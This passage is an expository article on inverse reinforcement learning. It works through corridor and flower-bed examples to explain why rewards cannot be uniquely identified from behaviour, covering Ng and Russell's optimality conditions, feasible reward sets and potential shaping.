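# Reward unidentifiability in inverse reinforcement learning, and effects that always accompany a goal

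## Inferring goals from behaviour: the background

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants by watching what it does. Engineers in machine learning use it to teach robots and route planners from human examples. Economists work on a closely related problem when they infer people's preferences from their choices. Both fields have the same difficulty, because quite different goals can lead to the same behaviour.

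A woman walks to the station every morning and cuts across a flower bed to get there. Each time, she arrives a little sooner and tramples some flowers. A neighbour watching from his window can think of at least three explanations. She may want to catch her train and never have thought about the flowers. She may be sorry about the flowers, but not enough to walk round them. Or she may have a grudge against the gardener and be using the train as a pretext. Her walk would look the same in all three cases, so the neighbour can't tell which explanation is right by watching it.

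### States, actions and value

The usual model for such a case is the Markov decision process, which describes choice over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) treats it as the common framework of the economic and the machine-learning work. A *state* is the situation at one moment, in as much detail as matters for what comes next, such as being at the gate, at the corner or in the station. In each state the agent chooses among *actions*. The *transition probabilities*, written P(s′ | s, a), give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. On a dry day, crossing the bed takes the walker to the station with probability 1; in deep mud it might get her there with probability 0.9 and leave her at the gate with probability 0.1. States, actions and transition probabilities make up the *environment*.

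The *reward function*, R(s, a), represents what the agent wants by assigning a number to each action in each state (or, in simpler versions, to each state). The number reflects only what she wants for its own sake, not for what it leads to. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 10 now, 9 after one step and 8.1 after two. A *policy* specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action.

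Two more quantities look ahead. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there onward if she acts as well as possible. The *Q-value* of an action is what she can expect if she takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′. In each state s, an optimal agent picks an action with the highest Q-value, and that value is V(s).

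Suppose the walker gets a reward of 10 on the step that brings her into the station and nothing for anything else. Crossing the bed takes one step, so its Q-value is 10. Going round by the corner takes two steps, with the reward on the second, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and she crosses the bed. Reaching the corner gives her no reward, but its value is 10 because the station is one step further on. If a fence went up round the bed and the neighbour saw her head for the corner every morning, he might wrongly conclude that she was rewarded for reaching it. An agent's choices reflect the sum of immediate and future reward, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, regard separating the two as the fundamental challenge of the subject.

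### The inverse problem

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer instead tries to infer the reward function that an agent is optimising. The observer is given the environment, the discount factor and the agent's behaviour, either as a complete policy or as a record of states and actions.

An observer can't infer an agent's goals from her behaviour without assuming something about how wants produce actions. Someone who always chose the worst option by her own lights would behave exactly like an optimal agent with the opposite tastes. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, name three assumptions on which most IRL algorithms rest. The agent may be optimal. She may be "Boltzmann-rational", taking better actions more often,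 with probabilities that grow exponentially with their Q-values. Or she may maximise "causal entropy", as if she earned a bonus for keeping her choices varied, which also leads her to favour the better actions without always taking the best one. All three describe an agent who is optimal apart from some noise. People are not quite like that, and Skalse and Abate point to observable differences between human data and data generated from these models. They also found that none of the three is robust to a mistake about the discount factor, which is a problem because researchers often choose that number more or less arbitrarily.

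The agent's choices also depend on her beliefs. If the walker wrongly thinks that the pavement is closed, she will cross the flower bed however much she likes flowers. Choices alone do not reveal both beliefs and wants, so the standard remedy is to assume that her beliefs match the true transition probabilities. Economists call this rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust call it a strong assumption. One can also hold the wants fixed and infer the beliefs. In a study of professional tennis servers that Rawat and Rust describe, the researchers took the reward as known (1 for winning the game, 0 for losing it) and inferred what the servers believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. The theoretical results on IRL mostly assume that the onlooker and the agent both know the environment, and that he has the right model of her rationality. Even then, he may be unable to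 determine the reward.

### Why not just copy the behaviour?

For some purposes, it is enough to copy an expert's behaviour. "Behaviour cloning" trains a machine to repeat an expert's actions without inferring their purpose. In an example from *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a cloned driver learns to turn right at a particular intersection, whereas IRL is used to infer which features of a route the expert cares about. IRL can also be used to copy behaviour. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that their algorithm produces a policy whose performance is close to the expert's, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, although it may never recover that reward. So for someone who wants the same job done in the same place, it matters little that several rewards fit the expert's behaviour.

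Knowing someone's reward function, rather than just their habits, matters when circumstances change. Suppose the council opens a paved path to the station that is just as quick as the flower bed. A copy of the walker's old habits contains nothing about the new path, but her reward function would determine whether she has any reason to prefer it. Economists call the general point the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model of the old rules is a poor guide to a new policy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily. The tax has varied so little that past behaviour could hardly show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated other rates. They found that lowering the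 tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

Sometimes researchers want to learn the reward itself. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, mentions health economists who study treatment decisions to measure how physicians weigh risk against benefit. Biologists have asked the same kind of question about animal behaviour.

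A learner that knows the reward can also hope to do better than its teacher, by finding a better way to achieve what the teacher wanted. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The resulting routes scored 16 to 24% better on a global measure of route quality. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, two founders of the field whom Jordan Alexander quotes in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They were describing the right reward function, but a wrong one that happens to fit the old behaviour is just as easy to transfer to new surroundings, along with its errors.

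### Too little data, and data that cannot help

An onlooker may fail to find the reward for two reasons that are easy to run together. One is that he has not watched for long enough. Suppose the neighbour wonders whether the walker always crosses the bed or goes round one morning in ten. He watches for a working week and sees five crossings. Someone who goes round one morning in ten would produce such a week with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so he has learned very little. After a hundred crossings in a row that probability is down to about one in 38,000, and he can drop the idea. Cao and colleagues give the general recipe: count how often the agent takes each action in each state. As long as the record keeps coming back to every state, these frequencies settle on the true policy. (An optimal agent may never visit some states at all, and then the onlooker does not find out what she would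 do there.)

More mornings do nothing for the neighbour's original question. Here are his three explanations as reward functions, with γ = 0.9 as before:

| Explanation | Reward for arriving | Reward for trampling | Q-value of crossing | Q-value of going round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She ignores the flowers | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| She regrets the flowers | 10 | −0.5 | 9.5 | 9 |
| She is after the flowers | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

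An optimal agent crosses the bed in every row. Each explanation therefore gives each observed morning a probability of 1, so the neighbour should give the explanations the same odds on the thousandth day as on the first. The reward is *unidentifiable*, meaning that even infinitely many observations would not determine it. Kang gives the general reason. If two rewards lead to the same policy in the same environment, the data have the same distribution under both, so no estimation method that uses only those data can tell the rewards apart.

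The neighbour can still rule out a dislike of trampling that is strong compared with her hurry. If trampling had a reward of −5 and arrival still had a reward of 10, crossing would be worth 5 and going round 9, so she would have gone round. Rewards of this sort are *partially identifiable*: the data narrow them down to a set of candidates, but not to a single one. The size of the set, and whether its members differ in ways that matter, depend on the case. Doubling every number in the table would not change her choice in any situation, so that ambiguity is harmless. The difference between the first row and the third would matter to the gardener.

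### Rewards and intentions

Even if the neighbour learned the walker's reward function exactly, he might not know what she intends. A reward function covers what she wants for its own sake, but people also intend the means to their ends, and a means can have a reward of zero. If she has to flatten the flowers to get a handcart through, she flattens them on purpose, even though she doesn't want them flat for its own sake. A positive reward does not prove an intention either. If she gets 10 for arriving and 0.1 for trampling flowers, she would cross the bed whether or not it had flowers in it, so arguably she does not cross it in order to trample them. Intention concerns what an agent acts to bring about, and a list of rewards is not enough to determine that.

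Also, a reward that fits someone's behaviour may not describe their mind. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that two methods can produce the same policy but give its reward different meanings, and that a learned reward can reflect beliefs or constraints that the modeller left out. The most common models differ in this way. When people in the same state choose differently, economists attribute this to temporary preferences that only the chooser can see, while entropy models assume an agent who benefits from varying her choices. Kang proves that, with matching scales, the two accounts imply exactly the same behaviour, so a good fit does not show which account is true of the person.

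### A short history

Control theorists and economists studied the inverse question before machine learning researchers did. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) asked for every cost function that a given rule for steering a system would minimise, which allowed for more than one answer. He solved the problem for linear systems with a single control and quadratic costs. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s. Daniel McFadden's 1973 work gave them a statistical model of preference for one-off choices among a few options, and in 1978 Thomas Sargent studied the demand for labour, a problem that unfolds over time. In 1987 John Rust extended McFadden's approach to sequences of choices and applied it to the replacement of bus engines. Machine learning researchers came to the problem largely independently. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended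 Abstract)*, Russell (1998) asked how to determine the reward an agent is optimising from measurements of its behaviour and a model of its surroundings. Cao and colleagues credit him with seeing that the question has no unique answer. Ng and Russell (2000) presented the first algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They used the term "degeneracy" for the fact that many rewards fit the same behaviour, and they gave the linear inequalities that a reward must satisfy for the observed policy to be optimal.

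## Which rewards make one observed policy optimal

The neighbour could check his three explanations one at a time by working out the Q-values under each. Ng and Russell found a test that covers every reward function at once. In its simplest form, the reward R(s) depends only on the agent's state, so a reward function is a list of numbers, one for each state. The onlooker knows the agent's whole policy, including what she would do in states she never reaches, and assumes it is optimal.

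### From the Bellman equations to a test

Let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities for action a, so that row s gives the chance of landing in each state after taking a in state s. P_π is the corresponding matrix for the policy π, and its row s is row s of P_a for the action a that π picks in s. R is the column of rewards, and I is the identity matrix. V^π is the column of values that the agent gets by following π, whether or not π is optimal.

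A Bellman equation splits a value into the reward now and the discounted value of what comes next. For an agent who follows π it reads

V^π = R + γP_πV^π

Collecting the V^π terms on one side gives (I − γP_π)V^π = R, and therefore

V^π = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R

The inverse matrix equals the sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) uses this expansion in its proofs. The entry in row s and column s′ is the expected number of times an agent who starts in s will be in s′, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying each entry in row s by the reward in s′ and adding the results gives the value of s.

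The policy is optimal exactly when the agent can't gain, in any state, by taking a different action once and then going back to π. (If no single departure pays, no series of departures pays either.) So the Q-value of the policy's own action, R(s) plus γ times the expected value of the next state, must be at least that of any other action a. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, shows the step that makes the rest easy: R(s) stands on both sides and drops out, and so does γ. What remains is a comparison of where the two actions lead, P_πV^π ≥ P_aV^π. Putting in the formula for V^π gives Ng and Russell's condition:

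(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

The inequality must hold in every row, so there is one requirement for each pair of a state and an alternative action. Each requirement is that a weighted sum of the unknown rewards must not be negative.

### A place on the way

A corridor has three places, A, B and C. The agent can go "forward" to the next place or "stay" where she is. The corridor ends at C, so both actions leave her there. The discount factor is 0.9. She walks from A through B to C and remains there for good. B is like a flower bed that she must cross to reach C.

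For this policy, the matrix (I − γP_π)⁻¹ holds these discounted visit counts:

| Starting from | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If R(A) = 0, R(C) = 1 and R(B) is left open, the rows give V(C) = 10, V(B) = R(B) + 9 and V(A) = 0.9R(B) + 8.1.

At A, going forward leads to B and staying keeps her at A, so going forward is optimal if V(B) ≥ V(A). This means R(B) + 9 ≥ 0.9R(B) + 8.1, or R(B) ≥ −9. At B, going forward leads to C and staying keeps her at B, so going forward is optimal if V(C) ≥ V(B). This means 10 ≥ R(B) + 9, or R(B) ≤ 1. C adds no condition because there is nothing to compare there. Her walk is therefore optimal for any R(B) from −9 to 1.

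She may like B (R(B) = 0.5, say) and leave it only because C is better, she may not care about it (0), or she may loathe it (−5) and put up with it because there is no other way to C. At the top of the range, where R(B) = 1, stopping at B is as good as going on to C. At the bottom, where R(B) = −9, the whole journey is worth 0, the same as staying at A.

The lower limit of the range is so low because the agent passes through B only once but receives C's reward forever. For a general discount factor γ, the lower limit is −γ/(1 − γ), which is −1 when γ is 0.5 and −99 when γ is 0.99, while the upper limit stays at 1. An observer who overestimates the agent's discount factor will therefore accept some negative rewards that her behaviour rules out.

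### The cone and the zero reward

Without fixing any of the three numbers in advance, the two conditions for the corridor are

R(A) ≤ 0.1R(B) + 0.9R(C) and R(B) ≤ R(C)

We can treat a reward function as a point in space with three coordinates. Each condition holds on one side of a plane through the origin. The reward functions that satisfy both conditions form a *cone*, which contains every positive multiple of each member and the sum of any two members. The same is true in every environment with finitely many states, though larger environments involve more planes and more dimensions.

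The origin, the reward function that is zero everywhere, lies on all the planes, so it always satisfies the inequalities. Every policy earns the same return under this reward, so every policy is optimal. The Gradient calls this solution "silly", but the inequalities don't exclude it. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, lists it as the first difficulty with using the inequalities as they stand. A reward that is the same in every state also satisfies them, for the same reason.

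Some policies are optimal only under a constant reward. Suppose rewards depend only on location, and someone moves back and forth forever between two rooms, X and Y, although she could stay in either. Her move from X is optimal only if V(Y) ≥ V(X), and her move from Y only if V(X) ≥ V(Y). The two values must be equal, which forces R(X) = R(Y), so an observer has to conclude that she doesn't care which room she is in. Komanduru and Honorio's geometric account includes a regime in which no non-zero reward explains the policy. This example is as close to that regime as possible, because a constant reward makes every policy optimal.

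### Two kinds of ambiguity

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity, both of which occur in the corridor. *Representational* ambiguity is between rewards that lead to the same behaviour in every environment. *Experimental* ambiguity is between rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the observed environment but different behaviour in some other environment.

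The two conditions imply that R(A) is never larger than R(C), and that the two are equal only if all three rewards are equal. So the onlooker can take any non-constant reward that meets both conditions, subtract R(A) from every number and divide by R(C) − R(A), which gives R(A) = 0 and R(C) = 1. This doesn't change the agent's behavior in the corridor or anywhere else, because subtracting a constant removes a bonus she would have received whatever she did, and dividing by a positive number only changes the units.

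Fixing R(A) and R(C) removed only the representational ambiguity, which is a matter of units. The observed policy shows only that R(B) lies between −9 and 1, and this remaining ambiguity is entirely experimental, because values in that range can lead to different behavior in another environment. For example, if the passage between B and C were blocked, an agent with R(B) = 0.5 would walk to B and stay there, while one with R(B) = −5 would stay at A.

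Amin and Singh classify the zero reward as a case of representational unidentifiability. Observing the agent in new environments does not rule it out, because every policy is optimal under a zero reward, including the policy an agent with strong preferences would follow.

### Choosing a candidate

Many users of IRL need a single reward function to work with, so someone has to choose. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* the choice rests on two preferences, which its authors call "natural heuristics". They prefer a reward under which the observed action beats the next best one by a wide margin, added up over all states. They also prefer small rewards, with as many zeros as possible. The resulting problem is to maximise

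(sum of the margins) − λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the rewards)

subject to the optimality condition and to a limit on the size of any one reward. Without that limit there might be no maximum, because doubling every reward doubles every margin. The number λ is a penalty that the user sets. Raising it gives a simpler reward function.

In the corridor, the margins add up to −R(A) − 0.9R(B) + 1.9R(C), leaving out the common factor γ. With the limit set to 1, every reward lies between −1 and 1. Each unit of negative reward at A then adds 1 to the total, each unit of negative reward at B adds 0.9, and each unit of positive reward at C adds 1.9. Each unit of reward, positive or negative, also subtracts λ. The first four rows of the table follow from this.

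| Rule | R(A) | R(B) | R(C) | R(B) when R(A) = 0 and R(C) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, λ below 0.9 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Margin, λ between 0.9 and 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Margin, λ between 1 and 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Margin, λ above 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Smallest rewards with every margin at least 1 | −0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Largest lead over a random walker | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The fifth row applies a rule that Komanduru and Honorio proposed instead, leaving out C, where the agent has no real choice. The last row uses a more recent suggestion from *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024), which still needs an extra step to exclude the zero reward. That step maximises the expert's lead over a policy that is probably bad, such as choosing actions at random. Here both policies start from A, and the limit is again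 1.

The final column puts the answers on a common scale. In the first row she hates B, but she hates A just as much, so B is neutral by comparison. With λ at 0.95, she likes B half as much as C, and at 1.05 B is neutral again. Her behaviour is the same throughout, and only the user's penalty changes. When λ is above 1.9, the penalty outweighs everything else and the rule returns the zero reward, which it was partly meant to avoid.

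Even the choice of units affects the outcome. Suppose the onlooker sets R(A) = 0 and R(C) = 1, which is harmless in itself, and then maximizes the total margin without a penalty or a limit on R(B). He gets R(B) = −9, the lowest value consistent with her walk. At that value, she does no better by leaving A than by staying there, but the total margin is still the largest possible because the margin gained at B exceeds the margin lost at A.

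No row in the table gives the right reward for an agent whose true reward for B is −5. A better margin couldn't fix this, because she walks exactly like an agent who is indifferent to B. Komanduru and Honorio say that the original criteria were chosen to get a unique solution. For each test in their own experiments, they generated thirty small random environments, estimated the transition probabilities from samples and compared their rule with Ng and Russell's. Given enough samples, their rule succeeded in almost every trial and Ng and Russell's succeeded in far fewer. But they counted a trial as a success if the learned reward made the observed policy optimal under the true transition probabilities. That standard is loose enough that every R(B) from −9 to 1 would count as a success in the corridor.

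A preference for simple rewards may still be sensible. Someone who believes that most people are indifferent to most places has a reason to favour R(B) = 0, but that reason comes from a prior belief about people, not from the observed walk.

### Keeping the whole set

Theorists increasingly try to recover the *feasible reward set*, which contains all rewards that make the observed policy optimal, rather than choose one of them. Metelli and colleagues proposed this in 2021. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, call this approach the most common framework in IRL theory and regard all rewards in the set as equally plausible explanations of the agent's behavior.

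They also point out that, without further assumptions, the feasible set can't be learned efficiently when there are very many states. They instead grade each reward by how far the agent's performance falls short of the best possible under that reward. In the corridor, if R(B) were 1.1, an agent starting from A would collect 9.09 by walking on to C and 9.9 by stopping at B, a shortfall of 0.81. If R(B) were 2, the shortfall would be 8.1. By this measure, 1.1 comes close to explaining the agent's behavior and 2 explains it badly. Every value of R(B) from −9 to 1 has a shortfall of zero, so the grades don't distinguish between rewards inside the feasible set.

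### An exact description

Ng and Russell's test decides whether a given reward passes. There is also a recipe that produces every reward that passes, once rewards may depend on actions as well as states. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) use it for problems with a fixed number of steps. With discounting, it is

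R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − penalty(s, a)

A reward makes the observed policy optimal exactly when it can be built from any number V(s) for each state and a penalty for each action, where the penalty is zero for actions the agent takes and any amount of zero or more for the others. V(s) is then the value of state s under that reward. The terms containing V are an instance of *potential shaping*, a change to the reward that depends only on moving between states and leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

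The reward functions that make this policy optimal can be very odd. Suppose V(A) = 0, V(B) = 100 and V(C) = 0, with a penalty of 1 for staying at A or B. The agent then loses 90 by leaving A, gains 100 by leaving B, and gets nothing at C. Walking to C is still optimal, because the discounted gain exactly offsets the loss, while staying at A or B incurs the penalty.

If every V(s) is zero and every penalty is 1, the recipe gives 0 for doing what the agent does and −1 for doing anything else. This proves a result in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), that any policy in any environment is optimal under some reward function. The woman who paces between two rooms no longer has to be indifferent, because she may simply like walking. So if rewards can depend on actions, behaviour in one environment can never show that an agent is not optimising anything.

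Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the exact result for a slightly more informative agent. She is optimal, and wherever several actions are equally good she takes each of them some of the time. Their Theorem 3.2 states that her policy determines the reward up to "optimality-preserving transformations". A new reward R′ belongs to the set if there is some function Ψ, one number per state, such that for every state and action

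E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under the true reward. E stands for the average over the possible next states, since the reward here may also depend on where the agent lands.

The proof uses the fact that at least one action reaches equality in every state. Ψ(s) is therefore the largest value that the left side takes in state s, which means that Ψ satisfies the Bellman equation for the best achievable value under R′. That equation has only one solution, so Ψ is the best achievable value, and the actions that reach equality are the optimal ones under R′. Conversely, if R′ has the same optimal actions as the true reward, the best achievable values under R′ can be used as Ψ.

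The earlier recipe still applies, except that the penalty on an action the agent never takes must now be greater than zero. In the corridor, R(B) must lie strictly between −9 and 1. The end points are excluded because, for example, an agent with R(B) = 1 would sometimes linger at B. The zero reward is excluded too. Almost the whole interval is still allowed, though, and so is a millionth of any remaining reward. The penalties can be any positive size, because an agent who always takes a best action never shows how much worse the others would have been, although one who sometimes makes mistakes does.

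Skalse and colleagues admit that the assumption may be demanding. Someone with two equally good routes to work may use the same one for years, and an observer who allows for this can no longer rule out the zero reward. They need a second assumption to rule out an agent who encodes her entire reward function in the decimal places of the probability that she picks one action over another.

The theorem also covers the set of all optimal policies. So every remaining reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward, and would work equally well for copying the agent in this corridor.

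### Places the agent never goes

So far the onlooker has known what the agent would do everywhere, but usually he has only a record of where she went. Suppose the corridor also has a side room D, with a door from A, and anyone in D can stay or go back to A. The agent walks past the door every time. Her reward for B is 0, which keeps the arithmetic simple and gives V(A) = 8.1 and V(B) = 9.

She doesn't go into D, so V(D) is at most 9. Staying in D for good would be worth 10 × R(D), so R(D) is at most 0.9. R(D) has no lower limit, so D might be slightly less pleasant than C or far worse. Knowing what she would do if she woke up in D would narrow the range, but the record doesn't show this. If she would leave, R(D) is at most 0.81; if she would stay, it lies between 0.81 and 0.9.

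Theorem 3.6 of Skalse and colleagues covers this case. The function Ψ must still exist for all states, and in the states she visits, equality must still hold for exactly the optimal actions. In unvisited states, any actions may be optimal, but the rewards there must not give her a reason to go and collect them. This restriction is weaker if rewards can depend on actions. For example, R(D) could be 100, which would make D worth 1,000 to anyone inside. If stepping through the door carried a penalty of more than 891.9, this reward would fit her observed behavior as well as no reward in D would.

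If an onlooker accepted only rewards that fit whatever she might do in D, R(D) would have to be exactly 0.81, the value that makes her indifferent between leaving and settling. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) proves a general version for problems with a fixed number of steps. A reward that fits every possible completion of the policy must make all actions optimal in any state the data don't cover. If the data miss at least one state at every stage, the remaining rewards have a trivial form that doesn't depend on the exact transition probabilities. Lazzati and colleagues therefore require only that the agent's policy earn the most reward possible from where she starts. By that definition, every R(D) up to 0.9 remains a candidate.

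## What the frequencies of choices add, and what they leave open

If the walker always crosses the flower bed, the neighbour can't tell how much she prefers it to going round. An agent who sometimes takes the worse action reveals more about the strength of her preference. Someone who goes round one morning in three probably prefers crossing only slightly, while someone who does so once in a thousand mornings must have a strong reason to cross. To estimate the strength of the walker's preference from such frequencies, the neighbour needs a model of how her choices vary.

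### From frequencies to Q-values

The usual model is the *soft-optimal* agent. Cao and colleagues write her policy as

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ)

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to her in state s. The positive number λ, often called the temperature, sets how erratic she is. With a very large λ she picks almost at random, and as λ shrinks towards zero she turns into the perfect agent. Her Q-values still add the reward now to the discounted value of what comes next, but the value of a state is now

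V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

with natural logarithms throughout. This *soft value* exceeds the best Q-value in the state by at most λ times the logarithm of the number of actions. The excess comes from the entropy bonus for varied choices. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain what the bonus is for: it lets an algorithm treat inferior actions as random mistakes. Without it, a few slips in a long record could rule out every reward except trivial ones such as zero.

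The two formulas together give π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ). When we compare two actions a and b in the same state, V(s) cancels:

λ log(π(a | s) / π(b | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

The odds between two actions measure the gap between their Q-values. With λ = 1, the gap is zero at even odds, 1.39 at odds of 4 to 1, and 4.60 at odds of 99 to 1.

The onlooker can't infer λ from the frequencies, because doubling λ and every reward leaves them unchanged. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) follow the standard practice of setting λ to 1 and measuring rewards in the resulting units. This fixes the scale by convention but doesn't remove the ambiguity.

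The formula also depends on the exact pattern of her mistakes. Someone who absent-mindedly takes the wrong turning one time in five shows odds of 4 to 1 whether the gap is 0.01 or 100, so her frequencies reveal only which action is better. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about people who judge which of two courses of events is better. If their errors follow the exponential pattern, a noisy judge is more informative than a perfectly consistent one, because how often the judgments disagree shows how far apart the two options are. Many other kinds of noise lack this property.

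### The corridor again

For a perfect agent in the corridor, with R(A) = 0 and R(C) = 1, the reward for the middle place B could lie anywhere from −9 to 1. Suppose instead that she is soft-optimal with λ = 1, and that γ is still 0.9. The equations above then imply that she moves on from B 67% of the time if she likes it, with R(B) = 0.5, and 99.8% of the time if she hates it, with R(B) = −5.

The onlooker can also work backwards. The odds at B give the difference between V(C) and V(B), and the equations for those two values then yield

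R(C) − R(B) = (1/γ) log(odds of leaving B) − log(2 × probability of leaving B)

The 2 appears because the agent has two actions at C. A frequency of 67% gives a difference of about 0.5, which narrows the interval for R(B) to a single value, about 0.5. The estimate is less stable when she rarely stays. A frequency of 99.7% would give R(B) = −4.8 and 99.9% would give −6.0, so the onlooker needs thousands of visits to B to trust it.

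He also needed to know that her reward depends only on where she is. In this corridor, that assumption is enough if he knows λ and γ. If the reward may also depend on what she does, a large ambiguity remains no matter how long he watches.

### Potential shaping

Give every state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and change the reward as follows:

R̃(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′)

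At each step, the change adds the potential of the agent's current state to her reward and subtracts the discounted average potential of the next state. The potential added one step later cancels, on average, the previous subtraction, and so on at each later step. The change therefore adds Φ(s) to her expected discounted total from s onward, whatever she does, so it gives her no reason to choose differently.

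Kang gives a short proof for soft-optimal agents. Let Q and V belong to the old reward, and try Q̃(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Φ(s) for the new one. Adding the same number to every Q-value in a state adds that number to the soft value, so Ṽ(s) = V(s) + Φ(s). Then

R̃(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Ṽ(s′)
= R(s, a) + Φ(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)
= Q(s, a) + Φ(s)
= Q̃(s, a)

because the two terms containing Φ(s′) cancel. So Q̃ solves the equations for the new reward, and since γ is below 1 they have no other solution. The policy depends only on Q̃ − Ṽ, which equals Q − V, and so it stays exactly the same. For a perfect agent the proof is identical, with the largest Q-value in place of the soft value.

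*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) is about designing rewards for training, rather than inferring them from behaviour. Engineers who train a machine by reinforcement learning often add small rewards for progress so that it learns faster, but these can backfire. For example, a machine that earns a point for every step towards the goal and loses nothing for stepping back can collect points forever by moving back and forth. The paper traces some well-known failures of this kind to extra rewards that do not come from a potential. Potentials based on distance or subgoals avoid the problem and can cut learning time substantially. The paper also proves a converse, that any other change to the reward, except rescaling, may alter the best policy unless the engineer knows more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens the conditions for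 that converse by treating shaping as a gradient, where the potential is like height on a map and the shaping term is like slope.

When the purpose is to get a policy, differences of scale or potential shaping "may be ignored", as Gleave and Toyer write, because they never change the optimal policy. But shaping matters to the neighbour, who wants to know whether the walker likes trampling flowers. Two reward functions that differ only by shaping can assign trampling a positive reward in one and a negative reward in the other.

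### One free number for each state

Potential shaping produces many rewards that fit the same frequencies. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues establishes that, for a soft-optimal agent in a known environment, it produces all of them. Take logarithms in the policy formula, rearrange, and write f for the reward and v for the value:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

The theorem applies to any policy that gives every action a positive probability. For any such policy and *any* function v, there is exactly one reward f for which a soft-optimal agent follows that policy and has v as its soft value. An observer can therefore choose any v and use the formula to compute a reward that explains all the behavior he saw.

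Under this f, the reward for an action plus the discounted value of what follows is λ log π(a | s) + v(s). If we divide this by λ, take the exponential and sum over the actions, we get exp(v(s)/λ), because the probabilities add up to 1. The soft value is therefore v(s), and the policy formula gives π(a | s).

Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. With n states and k actions in each, a reward function consists of nk unknown numbers. The observed policy supplies only k − 1 independent numbers per state, because the k probabilities sum to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state. One of these is harmless, because raising v by the same amount in every state adds a constant to the reward, but the other n − 1 are a real gap in what the onlooker knows.

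The recipe for a perfect agent had the same form, but it allowed a penalty of any size on the actions she never took. Here the penalty on every action is −λ log π(a | s), which the onlooker can measure from the frequencies of her choices. With λ = 1, an action she takes 20% of the time carries a penalty of 1.61, and one she takes 1% of the time carries a penalty of 4.61. The frequencies don't constrain the values any more than before.

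### Wanting the act, or wanting what follows

Two states are enough to see how much room this leaves. In A the agent can go to B or stay. In B there is nothing to do but remain. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose that she goes on 80% of the occasions when she is in A. The logarithm of 0.8 is −0.22 and that of 0.2 is −1.61. With v(A) set to 0, the formula gives a different reward function for every choice of v(B):

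| v(B) | Reward for going | Reward for staying in A | Reward per step in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 8.78 | −1.61 | −1 |
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 0 |
| 1.54 | −1.61 | −1.61 | 0.15 |
| 10 | −9.22 | −1.61 | 1 |

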